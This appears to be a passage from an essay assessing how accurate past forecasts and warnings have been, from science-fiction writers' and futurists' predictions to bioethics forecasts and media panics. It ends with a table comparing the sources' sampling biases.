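Karnofsky (2022), in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, judged people like Kahn more favorably. He was then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy and had argued that AI could make this the most important century in history. Critics had replied that nobody can predict that far ahead. He asked the research firm Arb Research to check predictions by Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, whom he chose because their stories had earned them the name "Big Three" of science fiction. The firm used only their non-fiction, so that good guesses that had made a writer famous would not count in the writers' favor. The main results covered predictions at least 30 years ahead.

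Asimov and Clarke got about half of their predictions right, and Heinlein about 35%. In 1964 Asimov correctly predicted that only unmanned craft would have landed on Mars by 2014, and that people would read documents on the screens of their telephones. He wrongly expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road. Karnofsky thought getting half right was impressive for predictions as specific as Asimov's.

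A reader objected that science fiction may become classic partly because its picture of the future holds up, so the choice may still favour good forecasters. Readers also disputed several of the firm's scoring decisions, including whether Heinlein's forecast of space travel meant any space travel or holidays on the moon. The headline rates leave out predictions the firm found ambiguous, including near misses, which a stricter judge would count as failures.

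Strict marking of other futurists gives far lower rates. Of 59 predictions in the list behind admirers' claim that the inventor Ray Kurzweil is 86% accurate, only four, or 7%, came true as written. By the same standard, the physicist Michio Kaku gets about 3% and the business writer Patrick Dixon 10%. Dixon's score includes some lucky hits. In 1998 he predicted that home workers would back up their files online because they would otherwise need thousands of floppy disks. People do back up online, but mainly for convenience, as larger portable disks were already on sale when he made the prediction.

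The measured accuracy of a set of forecasts can depend on how the ratings are combined. Volunteers rated 105 of Kurzweil's forecasts for 2019 on a five-point scale from true to false. Counting every rating separately, 12% were "true" and 52% "false". Averaging the ratings for each forecast first gives three true forecasts (3%) and 32 false ones (30%). Kurzweil was wrong much more often than right by either method, but averaging lowers both figures because it moves disputed forecasts toward the middle of the scale.

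The two sides therefore disagree mainly about how much credit to give a near miss. Their evidence is consistent with a hit rate of up to half under lenient judging and under a tenth under strict judging. The choice of standard matters as much for moral warnings, because people often warn only that a harm "may" happen. A lenient judge counts such a warning as correct if anything similar occurs, while a strict judge discards it.

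### Do technical forecasts do better than social ones?

According to *Futurism’s Track Record*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, futurists are much better at predicting what will be technically possible than at predicting its social consequences or which products will sell. The essay offers this as an impression, not a measurement.

There is little evidence that people predict technology better than its social effects. Kahn and Wiener's predictions were almost entirely technical, and more than half of them failed. Arb Research separated predictions about technology alone from those about its effects on the economy or culture, and Karnofsky thought that dividing the data this way did not change the picture. Some warnings about the internet contradict the claim. Clifford Stoll, for example, was wrong about what the network could do but right about how people would behave on it.

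A forecast from bioethics is a harder test because it was both technical and social. In 1974 Willard Gaylin, a psychiatrist who co-founded the Hastings Center for the study of medical ethics, imagined wards full of "neomorts", legally dead people whose brains had died but whose bodies machines kept alive for years to supply organs and blood and to serve as subjects for experiments. In *Lessons for the Future?*, a study of speculation in bioethics, Schick (2014) explains that such wards did not appear because these bodies rarely last long. Families and hospital staff also dislike keeping them on machines.

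The biological obstacle may be smaller than Schick thought. In 1998 the neurologist Alan Shewmon described a patient whose body had lasted more than 14 years after a diagnosis of brain death. In 2023 surgeons in New York kept a brain-dead man's body going for 61 days, with his family's consent, to test a pig kidney transplant. The experiments Gaylin foresaw have begun on a tiny scale, but no hospital farms the dead. If Shewmon is right, people's reluctance held the practice back more than biology did, and Gaylin's main mistake was underestimating that reluctance.

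Schick suggests reading the essay as a thought experiment about organ donation in the 1970s, not as a forecast. Readers who find wards of neomorts repulsive should then ask whether taking organs from one such body is different. This is a fair way to use the essay, but a critic could excuse any failed forecast like this, so a scorer should accept the defense only when the author said at the time that the work was a thought experiment.

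Schick doubts that bioethicists can forecast social effects early enough to be useful. He relies on David Collingridge's dilemma, set out in 1980, that nobody can foresee a technology's harms while it is new and easy to control, and that it is hard to control once the harms are visible. His main example is genetic testing. From 1990 the US government paid for research on the ethical, legal and social implications of mapping human genes. The task force on genetic testing assumed that people would get their results from doctors, and its 1997 report barely mentioned sales to the public. By the time regulators warned 23andMe in November 2013 that it lacked approval, it and similar companies had tested hundreds of thousands of customers.

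He adds that bioethicists can't name a serious pitfall they averted. That may be too harsh. In 2008 Congress banned health insurers and employers from discriminating on the basis of genetic tests, and researchers in the same programme had urged this since the early 1990s. But few cases were known, so nobody can show how much discrimination the law prevented.

Daniel Callahan, the other founder of the Hastings Center, disputed the idea that ethicists are always late. In The Hastings Center's *Why Is Ethics Too Often Playing Catch Up?* he wrote that people had discussed genetic engineering and prenatal testing long before either was possible. He also wrote that criticism can drive researchers out of sight, which makes outcomes hard to count because nobody learns of the failures. His example was Edwards and Steptoe, who he said neither talked nor published about IVF. This is an exaggeration,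 since they reported in *Nature* in 1969 that they had fertilised human eggs, and in *The Lancet* in 1976 that a pregnancy had failed.

### Recurring panics about new media

Some psychologists think fears about social media repeat older mistakes. *The representation of adolescent social media use* lists "reading addiction" in the eighteenth century, radio in the 1940s, then television and games. *Social media and moral panics* adds penny dreadfuls (cheap Victorian crime stories), pinball machines, comic books and violent videotapes.

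Amy Orben's *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (2020) explains why similar panics recur with each new technology. It opens with a 1941 study in which the paediatrician Mary Preston judged more than half of the children she examined to be badly addicted to crime dramas on film and radio. Orben's cycle has four stages. A new technology alarms parents and the press. Politicians then ask scientists for answers instead of deciding for themselves. The scientists have no theory that carries over from the last technology, so they start again. Before they reach a conclusion, a newer technology arrives, and parents and the press start worrying about that instead.

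Her account explains why research comes too late, as it did with Instagram, but it doesn't show that the earlier fears were false, because nobody has scored them one by one. Comic books look like a false alarm, since the historian Carol Tilley found in 2012 that Fredric Wertham, their leading critic, had altered his evidence. The record on television is mixed. Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro compared American cities that got television at different times, and reported in 2008 that watching it before school age had not lowered children's later test scores. But in a 1999 trial by Thomas Robinson, children who were taught to watch less gained less weight than others.

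*What I didn't grow up with is dangerous*, a 2023 study, attributes the pattern to people worrying less about a technology they have used themselves. This could be because experience corrects a baseless fear or, equally, because people get used to a real harm.

### How the cases were chosen

All these lists have a selection problem. The *Late Lessons* volumes mostly describe warnings that proved right, lists of panics contain fears that faded, and critics of regulation collect its failures. A fair sample has to include warnings regardless of how they turned out. Two earlier collections came close, though each covered a single subject. Mazur's *True Warnings and False Alarms* examined health scares from 1948 to 1971, and Yusuf collected nuclear forecasts from declassified documents.

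| Source | Sample | Who chose it | What counted | Result | Likely bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hansen and Tickner | 88 alleged false alarms | Mostly critics of regulation | High confidence that a regulated risk was not real | 4 accepted | Too few false alarms |
| AI Impacts | 20 early precautions | The group, its contacts and people seeking a reward | Foresight, not accuracy | Average 5.6 out of 10 | Toward famous cases |
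| Open Philanthropy | Studies of forecasts ten or more years ahead | Its staff | Varied by study | No usable rate | Toward forecasts precise enough to check |
| Muehlhauser | 100 technical forecasts for 2000 | Kahn and Wiener | Eight experts' average rating | About 45% right | Unclear: vague items could go either way |
| Karnofsky | Non-fiction by three novelists | Their fame for fiction | Judged right, with ambiguous cases left out | About 35–50% right | Toward success |
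| Strict marking | Kurzweil, Kaku and Dixon | Wikipedia's list of futurists | True as written | 3–10% right | Toward failure |
| Schick | A few forecasts in bioethics | Schick | Whether events matched the forecast | Mostly failures | Toward failure: chosen to support an argument |
| Orben | Past fears about new media | Orben, from historical research | Not scored | No rate | Toward fears that faded |
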